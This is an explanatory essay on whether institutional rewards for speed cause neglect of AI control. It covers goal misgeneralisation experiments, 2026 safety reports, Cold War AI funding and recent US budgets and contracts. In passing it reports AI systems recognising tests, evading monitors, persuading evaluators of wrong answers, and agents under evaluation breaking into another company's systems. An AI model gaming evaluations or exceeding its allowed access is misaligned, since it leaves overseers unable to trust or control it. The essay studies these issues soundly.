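# Why governments, universities and investors speed up AI development while the control problem is unsolved, and what critics say

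## The claim that AI is advancing faster than the means to control it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies build most of them, but governments, universities and investors supply much of the money, trained people and political support. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) expected that year's investment in AI to exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

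The control problem is that nobody yet knows how to ensure that very capable AI systems do what people intend, or that people can correct or stop them when they do not. Critics say that the institutions behind frontier AI reward speed while work on this problem lags. Defenders of speed reply that a country or company that slows down gives up security, prosperity, or influence over the technology's safety.

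### A program that learned the wrong goal

A simple video game shows how a system can end up with a goal its makers never intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Collecting the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The trained network played well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and finished at the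 right-hand end.

The designers correctly specified a reward for getting the coin alone. But during training, getting the coin and going right earned the same score, so the reward did not distinguish between them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the reward the designers meant the intended objective, $R$, and the reward that fits the agent's actual behaviour the behavioural objective, $R'$. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent, in conditions unlike its training, keeps its skill but scores badly on $R$ because it acts as if it were maximising $R'$. An agent that forgot how to jump would also score badly, but incompetence can only cause accidents, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about much worse outcomes.

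Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of that path averaged over agents that each pursue some reward function, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability averaged over programs that nobody has optimised for anything. If the reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average, the agent is competently pursuing a goal other than that reward.

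In CoinRun the failure is easy to fix. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more often, and more variation helped more. A second team reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But this fix only works if somebody knows which two things the training has confused. That is obvious in a platform game, but it was less obvious in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape although nobody had designed it to.

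These experiments used small networks in toy worlds. They show that a correct reward does not guarantee that a system will learn the intended goal, but they do not show how often frontier systems go wrong in this way.

### Why the problem counts as unsolved in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, chaired the report. It too uses the coin to illustrate one of two ways in which a system becomes misaligned, that is, acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The other is a badly chosen target. In one experiment that the report describes, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were right, without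 making them right more often.

Bengio and colleagues call alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, an open scientific problem. They say that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold, but that computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a given harmful behaviour. Computer scientists often cannot trace how an input led to an output, because the computation runs through billions of adjustable numbers. Tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards, partly because leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Training against this sort of evasion reduces it, but can also produce a model that gets round the monitor instead of doing the task properly.

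Many safeguards work to some degree. The same authors judge that general-purpose systems are, on the whole, becoming more reliable and secure, and that users now find it harder to get harmful outputs from them. But there is still no guarantee that safeguards will work, and no good reason yet to assume that methods that work on present systems will work on much more capable ones.

How alarming this claim is depends on what "losing control" means, and two official definitions differ considerably. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. This would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, they concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of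 Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) used a lower threshold, under which control is lost when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, was writing in September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It found that halting the incident gave no assurance of control over more capable agents, but it declined to predict a severe loss of control. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel's preliminary report had already stated in July that science offers no guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions.

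The agreement among these three documents is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Casper and Mindermann also worked on the Report. Many other people, including government nominees, did review or contribute to the texts.

### Two kinds of research, and who pays for mistakes

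Capability research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research, which includes work on the control problem, makes them less likely to cause harm. The boundary between the two varies from study to study. Casper and Mindermann divide safety research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and societal resilience, such as screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Under this definition, much safety research has little to do with controlling a very capable AI system. Some of it is also hard to distinguish from product development, because an agent that stops making mistakes is both safer and easier to sell.

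Critics usually explain a shortage of safety research as the result of an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those whose decisions cause it. Bengio and colleagues apply this idea to AI companies, since many harms from AI affect third parties. When somebody uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, the person in the image suffers the psychological and social harm, not the developer. If the harm is also diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, a company has even less reason to spend money preventing it.

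Suppose three more months of testing would cost a company $100 million in lost sales but prevent $300 million of expected harm. The company itself would bear $40 million of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. The delay would make society as a whole $200 million better off but the company $60 million worse off, so the company releases without the extra testing.

On this account, competition makes the trade-off harder, because a developer that delays a model for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues extend the point to states, which increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important and may hold back on safety measures if they think other countries are not taking them. Courts could in principle make companies pay for the harms their systems cause. But it is hard to trace a harm to one design choice, and several firms and the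 user may share responsibility, so it is unclear how far existing liability law will do this.

The authors write that market dynamics "may" create this mismatch between company incentives and the interest of society. The hedge is appropriate because they are applying a standard economic argument and do not measure how much safety work companies leave undone. They also note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on whether these work in the long run.

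The institutions around the companies have their own reasons to want speed:

- Governments hope for military strength, growth and a domestic industry that does not depend on a rival state.
- Universities compete for grants, publications, students and industrial partners, and a researcher who arrives second with a result gets much less credit for it.
- Investors gain when the companies they own become more valuable. Those who supply venture capital (money for young private companies in return for shares, in the hope that a few gain enormously in value) can lose only what they put in, however much damage a company does to outsiders.

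### Three claims inside one

"AI is advancing too fast because institutions reward speed" bundles together three claims, each of which could be false while another is true:

- (a) Institutions reward speed in AI development.
- (b) Work on the control problem is too small, or grows too slowly.
- (c) The rewards for speed cause that neglect.

Even if institutions reward speed, work on control might still be adequate. A government can fund both data centres and a safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. A fast-growing company may have more to spend on safety research than a slow one. Customers can also give companies a reason to do this work. Casper and Mindermann count worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so a company that wants sales has a reason to make its agents more reliable and secure.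 If the control problem is easier than the critics fear, a modest effort may be enough.

Claim (b) also needs a standard, since "too small" means little unless someone says what size would be enough. "Too slowly" at least suggests a comparison of two rates, and Bengio said in an interview, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), that advances in AI still come much faster than progress in managing the risks. There are rough measures of capability. One is the length of time AI agents can work on their own, which doubled about every seven months on average between 2019 and 2025, according to a figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. Control has no accepted measure of that kind, so for now the comparison rests largely on expert judgement.

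Even if work on control does fall short, the rewards for speed might not be the cause. There may be too few trained people, or no idea worth funding at ten times the present scale. Bengio and colleagues list gaps in scientific understanding separately from market failures, and a company in no hurry would face those gaps too. Casper and Mindermann, however, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, a lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though carelessness or a shortage of staff could still explain some of the shortfall, and both can occur without a race.

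### Who holds what

The critics who fear loss of control usually assert all three claims. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were building these systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that an agent with complete freedom to write and run its own code could override human control. Other critics object to concentrated power and to harms that people already suffer. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru criticised the emphasis on rogue machines, especially when it comes from people who have invested billions of dollars in AI companies. These critics can accept that institutions reward speed but think the neglected work is on present harms and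 concentrated power. The two groups overlap, and Bengio himself told Transformer that the use of AI to entrench monopolies or politicians gets too little attention. Defenders of speed often accept (a) and see nothing wrong with it. They argue that a rival state may get there first, that delay postpones cures and economic growth, and that safety researchers need capable systems to study. Some experts doubt the premise because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the capabilities needed to escape control, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

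### What evidence could settle

For (a), the relevant evidence is what institutions pay for and what they penalise, as shown by budgets, procurement, share prices, investment terms, and university hiring and promotion criteria. Official speeches are weaker evidence, since a minister can praise both safety and speed but fund only one of them.

The usual way to test claim (b) is to calculate the share of money, papers, staff or computing power that goes to safety research. The result depends heavily on what counts as safety research and on whether the total covers all of AI or only frontier AI. The share can also fall while safety research grows quickly, if capability research grows faster. Even a precise figure would not show how much work the control problem needs.

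Causation, claim (c), is the hardest to establish because it depends on what institutions would have done under different rewards. A formal model can show that competition leads rivals to cut safety under stated assumptions, but someone still has to check those assumptions against real companies and states. Researchers can vary the rewards directly in experiments, but usually with volunteers and small stakes. Surveys record what people believe or say they would accept, which may differ from what they do when a rival is about to release a product. The closest thing to a direct test is a case in which a real institution had to choose between speed and caution with something significant to lose. Such cases are few, and each has several possible explanations.

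## The historical record: state-funded AI and its critics before 2023

Public money paid for much of the early work on AI, and university laboratories did a large part of it. Warnings that people might lose control of the machines are about as old as that work. The historical record provides a first test of the claim that institutions reward speed, and it includes the reasons that officials and researchers gave at the time.

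### Military patrons and university laboratories

In the early 1950s, American officials feared an attack by Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons. With Air Force money, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to design SAGE, a network of computers that would take in radar data and direct fighter aircraft. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland, 2002), the first of the large SAGE machines went into service in July 1958. The state had paid much of the early cost, and IBM, which manufactured the machines, then used what it had learned in the commercial computers that began its long dominance of the industry.

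AI researchers gained their own patron in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-term research, opened an Information Processing Techniques Office. Its first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted computers to help people by extending their abilities. Later in the decade, the office had contracts with seventeen computer research centres. According to *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), an overview in the journal *Communications of the ACM*, the agency historically gave only about 10% of its budget to computer science and most of the rest to ordnance and aerospace. That was still a lot of money for such a young discipline.

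At first the agency asked for little in return. Roland writes that when Congress or the armed services pressed it, the agency justified its computing programmes strictly by their contribution to national security, but in practice it cared little whether a technology was military or civilian. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to funding research with a direct relationship to a military function. Later directors differed in how narrowly they interpreted their duty to the armed forces. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* cites George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, as an early example of a narrow interpretation. Tony Tether, director from 2001, made many grants conditional on one of the services setting aside money to continue the project.

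The government funder rewarded military usefulness, sometimes loosely defined, and for years tolerated slow, exploratory work. It did not set tight schedules for machine intelligence until 1983.

### Wiener on machines that outrun their makers

One of the clearest early warnings came from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT. He gave a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued against the common belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

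His counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It scored possible moves by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. Between games it reviewed the record of past play and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using a strategy nobody had taught it.

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he worried that one much faster than its operators may finish a task long before they understand how the machine did it. Operators need information as well as a switch to stop a machine. Wiener compared an operator who lacks that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He concluded that our understanding of machines should develop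 in step with their performance. Today's critics also compare how fast the two advance.

If nobody can interfere in time, the outcome depends heavily on the original instruction. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might sacrifice national survival to win on points if its rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. People therefore needed to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired and not "a colorful imitation of it". The CoinRun agent is a harmless example of a similar mismatch.

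Wiener also compared the designer to a slaveholder, who wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient. He thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He ended by discussing science, a process so slow that each scientist sees only a small part of it. He thought knowledge was better than ignorance, but he called it a "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

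Wiener based all this on checkers, amateur chess and analogy. He had no way to estimate how likely a disaster was, and he did not propose slowing down.

### Good, who warned and wanted to build

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing as expecting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could outstrip people. Since designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine better than any human at all such tasks could design a still better machine, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In a 1959 IBM lecture, which Stafforini quotes on his website, Good wrote that this might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human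 race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Unlike Wiener, Good was cheerful about it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that all this would happen by 1978 and judged it well worth the price. He wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he suggested, the two machines could meet at a summit and decide to join together. He was at least half joking, but he had seen that rivalry between states was part of the problem.

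Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. A little further on, Good writes that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people would have to rely on the machine's advice about control before they knew whether they controlled it. Later quotations also tend to omit the proviso. The blog flyingpenguin prints the whole passage, but the quotation site organism.earth ends the sentence at "the last invention that man need ever make".

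Good both saw the danger and wanted speed, which makes it hard to divide the field into two camps along those lines. He changed his mind late in life. James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that in an autobiographical note of 1998, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", and wrote that international competition left people unable to prevent machines from taking over.

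### Two objections from the 1970s

In 1973 the Science Research Council, the British government's main funder of university science, published a survey of AI it had commissioned from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. Lighthill found value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but he was far more critical of the work on general-purpose robots that was meant to connect the two. Much of his case rested on combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. A program with 30 options at every step has 900 possible sequences after two steps and 729 million after six. Methods that worked on toy problems therefore failed on real ones. The council cut its support, and British AI research shrank to a handful of universities.

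Lighthill complained that AI did not work. The British funder stopped paying when the returns looked poor, and the danger of overly capable machines played no part in its decision. The episode counts against the idea that governments always push AI forward.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should not be given to computers even if computers can do them. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning typed remarks into questions, and was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He also asked his colleagues what their research was for. ARPA was paying university laboratories to develop speech recognition, and Weizenbaum pointed out that the military sponsors hoped to control weapons by voice and that a government could use the same technology to monitor telephone calls. He saw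 no reason to advise his students to work on it.

Speech recognition is now in everyday use, and people who cannot type depend on it, so Weizenbaum listed too few uses for it. His point about patrons is harder to dismiss, because a laboratory that depends on military grants has little reason to ask whether a project should exist. He was concerned with human responsibility and the power of institutions, which puts him closer to today's critics of concentrated power than to those who fear rogue machines.

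### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American answer

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. American computer scientists and politicians saw it as a challenge to their lead. On 28 October 1983 DARPA, the American defence research agency, issued its own plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), which promised a new generation of machine intelligence and put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. Britain responded to Japan the same year with the Alvey programme, a decade after the Lighthill report.

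Roland's history suggests that Japan mainly helped to sell the American programme rather than causing it. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, conceived the initiative as what Roland calls "a source of patronage for his professional family", and worked out a rationale that would be respectable in Washington. Kahn also believed in the rationale, and said that the nation that dominated information processing would hold the keys to world leadership in the next century. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, then linked Kahn's idea to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. Roland also gives weight to advances in chip design and to the Falklands War, which had shown how vulnerable a major power was to "smart" weapons. The plan's executive summary does not mention Japan. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* likewise describes competition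 with Japan as a real but secondary motive for policymakers, who were mainly concerned about the Soviet Union.

A foreign programme can thus speed up a domestic one even if fear of it is not the main motive of anyone in charge. People who already want funding can cite the foreign programme, and legislators find that argument hard to refuse.

In the plan, DARPA set deadlines by working backwards from three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle group. The date of each demonstration determined when vision, speech and expert reasoning had to be ready, which determined when the hardware had to be ready. DARPA called this "pull". Industry was to build the applications using the results of university research, and DARPA would rely on expert advice to select participants for the most advanced AI ideas.

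The plan budgeted $50 million for 1984: $26 million for the technology base, $16 million for infrastructure, $6 million for the military applications and $2 million for support. The total was to triple by 1986. The cost table had no separate heading for reliability or control, though the technology base could have included some such work.

DARPA recognised that machines could behave badly in new situations. One of its main arguments for the programme was the story of a radar that could track aircraft through evasive manoeuvres. An enemy who had the same model sent in planes in groups of four, which suddenly scattered in four directions. The radar jittered around their midpoint until it lost them all, and reprogramming it took several days. DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed machines that could adapt on their own. In the plan, it conceded that commanders were worried about how autonomous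 systems would behave as peace turned into war. It also observed that defence against nuclear missiles would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, in complex conditions that were very hard to predict.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a new organisation of American computer scientists, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In December 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman published the group's assessment of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argued that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, that AI does not remove this limit, and that no test before a war can reproduce the war. They therefore opposed using such systems for decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

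Both sides agreed that rigid programs fail in situations their programmers did not anticipate. They disagreed about whether more intelligence would fix this or only replace those failures with ones that were harder to foresee. A learning system can handle unanticipated situations, which supports DARPA's position, but it can also fail in unexpected ways, as the maze and platform-game experiments in the previous section show on a small scale.

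Other critics objected to the spending itself. Emma Rothschild of MIT cited the programme as an example of misdirected economic policy, according to *Strategic Computing in the New York Review of Books* (Newman, 1984), a message to fellow researchers on a computer network. *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* lists Jacky's own articles from the period, including a 1985 article on why software would be a serious problem for Reagan's proposed missile shield. The programme also had defenders in the profession. The overview in *Communications of the ACM* judged *Strategic Computing* ambitious, and perhaps flawed by overscheduling and problems of definition, "but basically sound".

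According to Roland, DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research by 1993 and produced some remarkable technical successes, but had not achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the programme's weak parts, kept the strong ones and continued with much the same strategy under the name "high performance computing". DARPA supported Roland's research for a time but later withdrew its funding, and it never gave him full access to its records.

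### Research moves into companies

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on labelled images. Such networks improved with more data and computing power, and large internet companies had plenty of both. Google bought the Toronto team's small company the next year. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that had trained a program to play Atari games.

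Ian Hogarth's essay *AI Nationalism* (2018) puts the price of DeepMind at £400 million. Hogarth, a British technology investor, estimated that the laboratory would have had to raise close to half a billion dollars by 2018 to carry out similar plans on its own. He cites a McKinsey estimate that the largest technology companies spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, when the US government spent $1.2 billion on unclassified AI research. The two totals cover different things, and the second leaves out classified research, but both could be quite inaccurate and the gap would still be large.

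Governments now needed companies that did not depend on them. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against the company's work for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Weizenbaum had raised a similar question about military work with university researchers four decades earlier, but a laboratory that depended on defence grants would have found it much harder to refuse than Google, which had other customers.

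### National strategies and AI nationalism

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the match helped set off the next round of state programmes. South Korea, Lee's home country, announced $863 million for AI research over five years, partly in response. Go has deep roots in Chinese culture, and Hogarth calls AlphaGo's win a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. The Obama White House also published a report on AI in 2016, which people in China read closely. In 2017 China adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

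Canada announced a national AI strategy a few months before China did, and other governments followed. In April 2019, New Statesman (2019) listed France and India among the countries with national strategies. According to Hogarth, France promised €1.5 billion over four years in March 2018, and South Korea raised its plan to $2.2 billion that May. His figures are second-hand and best read as rough estimates. For one Chinese semiconductor fund, he gives $21.9 billion in one place and an estimate of about $140 billion in another.

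The language of these years resembles Kahn's. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation that leads in AI would be "the ruler of the world", a remark the political scientist Horowitz cites in a study of AI and the balance of power. In a 2021 report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said that America must win an AI competition with China. An essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, quotes the report as the epitome of AI nationalism, which treats one country's gain as another's loss.

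The term comes from a forecast by Hogarth. He expected machine learning to unsettle relations between states by making some economies much richer than others, changing warfare, and eventually speeding up science. Governments would respond by backing their own companies, blocking foreign takeovers and competing for talent. He thought total investment in AI could reach 10 to 100 times its 2018 level if governments came to see what was at stake. That would probably speed up progress, which would raise the stakes again.

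Hogarth ranked the measures open to governments roughly by how often they had used them, from research grants at the top, through bans on foreign investment and partnerships, to nationalisation at the bottom. He expected governments to use the measures near the bottom much more. He was right that they would go further than research grants, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. But he wrongly predicted that the US government would not bring antitrust cases against Google or Amazon because it would want strong companies to compete with China's. The Justice Department sued Google in 2020, so rivalry with China evidently did not override every other aim of American policy.

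Like Good, Hogarth favoured a version of what he warned about. He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that AI would become a global public good, run by an international non-profit organisation. But he also wanted Britain to spend more and protect its AI companies, so that it would have some influence when the large powers negotiated. He thought it naive to expect governments to cooperate from the start. In 2023 he became chair of the government taskforce that grew into the UK's safety institute.

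### What the past says about present risk

From the Soviet bombers of the 1950s to China in 2021, supporters of state programmes pointed to a rival, and legislators funded the programmes. This is good evidence that governments have often rewarded progress in computing and AI for the sake of their position relative to rivals. It is weaker evidence about motives because, as Kahn's case illustrates, a rival may be the most persuasive argument for a programme without being its supporters' main reason. The cases are also biased, because historians write about the big programmes that went ahead and seldom about proposals that cited a rival and got no funding.

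The early record contains little evidence on whether the rewards for speed caused a neglect of control. Wiener had described the control problem by 1960, but for decades there was hardly any organised research on it, so governments had little funding to divert. The machines of the time also could not do what their sponsors wanted, so nobody had to choose between speed and control.

Sceptics can draw only limited conclusions from history, because nobody built the machine that Good described. He expected it by 1978, then more probably than not within the twentieth century, and DARPA expected machine intelligence within about a decade. All of these forecasts failed, which is a reason to distrust confident dates. But the failures don't test Good's warning that if people build such a machine, they will need some way to control it. Testing that warning requires looking at systems that can already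 act on their own, and at what the institutions behind them now fund.

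## Government plans and budgets since 2023

Since 2023 governments have backed AI with plans, money, contracts and legal changes. The United States, home to most frontier AI companies, has used all of these on a large scale. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The White House's online summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, begins by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's full introduction, reprinted in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments by researchers at the Washington think tank CNAS, compares the contest to the space race. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) described the plan as a green light for industry to move as fast as it wants.

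### How public support changes a developer's choice

Whether public support makes a developer hurry depends on the kind of support. Take again the company that skips three more months of testing because waiting would cost it $100 million in sales and save it only $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers. A subsidy makes the company richer, but it only affects this decision if it changes one of the two figures. Governments have several instruments, and they work differently:

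- A research grant pays for work that might not otherwise happen. It leaves both figures alone unless it comes with a deadline or goes to whoever finishes first, and it can pay for safety research as easily as for capability research.
- A defence contract adds a large customer. If the armed forces will place a $50 million order with whichever company is ready first, waiting may cost $150 million instead of $100 million. But the armed forces can also insist on reliability, which gives the company a reason to test.
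- Tax relief makes data centres cheaper, while public land, quick permits and early access to power let them open sooner. Developers can then train larger models earlier. A company that has borrowed to build also loses money every month its chips stand idle, which adds to the cost of waiting.
- A state equity fund buys shares in private companies. The companies get capital they need not repay, and the government gains if they become more valuable, so it has a financial reason not to slow them down.
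- Limits on regulation can change both figures. If the law made every company test for three months, customers would have nowhere else to go, and waiting would cost each company much less than $100 million. If the government narrows liability, the $40 million shrinks.

The last of these needs no public money, so a government may be doing much more to speed up AI than its budget shows.

### Grants for science, and where the money comes from

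The largest American grant programme for AI funds its use in research. The White House promised in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) to connect scientific data with the most advanced American AI. The mission had no defined budget at first, but in March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million to teams from national laboratories, universities and industry. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that first-phase awards would be $500,000 to $750,000 and second-phase awards $6 million to $15 million over three years. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, justified it by citing competition with China and said the country had no time to spare.

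Funding for the Genesis Mission grew quickly. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the mission, with 278 projects and more than 15 participating agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Officials chose the projects from over 5,000 applications (The Next Web, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The Department of Energy (2026) reported that partners had committed at least $800 million more.

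At least part of the $5 billion pledge looks like a transfer from other science to AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a congressional committee on the day of the announcement that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The White House did not say in its announcement how much each agency would contribute or over how many years.

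Very little of it appears to be meant for the control problem. The White House listed 18 scientific challenges, none of which is about keeping AI systems under control. They include childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials and the analysis of space data. In another, government scientists will use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. One challenge, the early detection of biological threats, would count as safety research under Casper and Mindermann's broad definition, because it makes society more resilient.

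US federal spending on non-defence AI research is small next to private investment. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts it at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had urged federal spending of $16 billion for 2025 and $32 billion for 2026, so actual spending in 2025 was about a fifth of the target. CSIS argues that companies mostly pay for late-stage work they can sell, while governments pay for early ideas whose benefits no single company can capture. Its examples of research that companies underfund include interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output, which is also part of the work on the control problem.

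The budget request for 2027 is stronger evidence of neglect than the gap between a budget and what a commission wanted, since commissions usually ask for more than they get. Liu reports that the NSF, for decades the main federal funder of basic science, received about $8.8 billion in both 2025 and 2026, and that the president asked for $4.0 billion for 2027, a cut of 55%. Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but worried that it came alongside this cut, because the NSF had paid for decades of the research behind today's AI. The NSF answered that its work and the Genesis Mission complement each other. Congress decides the final budget, so the request only shows what the administration wanted. But some money was already slow to arrive. In July, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed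 NSF grants, and he said he did not know the details.

These choices don't fully fit the critics' account. The administration proposed to halve the budget of an agency that helped create the field of AI, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted AI progress above all else. It seems to prioritize the use of AI and the speed of private industry, and to give much less weight to basic research. Cutting basic research would probably hurt both capability and safety work.

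### Defence contracts

Contracts are a better guide to what the government wants to buy. For the Brookings Institution study *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for descriptions containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They ran this search three times, each time covering the contracts since their last count.

| Contracts that took effect | Number | Money obligated | Potential value | Obligated share |
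|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

Obligated money is what the government has legally committed to pay. Potential value is what it would pay if it took up every option and placed every order that the contracts allow. A five-year agreement with a ceiling of $1 billion and a first order of $20 million adds $20 million to obligated money and $1 billion to potential value. Most of the potential value in the latest batch comes from agreements like this, in which each order is priced separately. The government may therefore never spend the full $91.8 billion in potential value, and even the $7.2 billion in obligated money can include money it has not yet paid out.

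The government still obligated roughly seven times as much per month in the last batch, which covers about 30 months, as in the one before it, which covers about 20. The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion of the potential value, or about 99%. The health department is second, with $138 million.

A keyword search is imprecise. It counts a logistics contract in full even if the contract mentions AI only in passing, and it misses a contract for a weapon that contains AI if the description lacks the keywords. Denford and colleagues also credit the Defense Department with 657 contracts in a batch of only 489. The exact totals deserve some caution, but only a very large error would change the overall picture of fast growth concentrated in one department.

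The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" while making sure that it is secure and reliable. Under the plan, once they have successfully automated a task, they should switch permanently to the AI version as quickly as practicable.

A customer as large as the US government can also punish companies that refuse its terms. Denford and colleagues recount that earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its tools be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defense secretary labelled the company a supply chain risk, which effectively ended its work for the Pentagon and the rest of the government. The dispute was about how people may use AI, and had little to do with whether people can control it. But other developers could see that a company that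 sets its own limits may lose more than a single contract.

### Land, power and taxes
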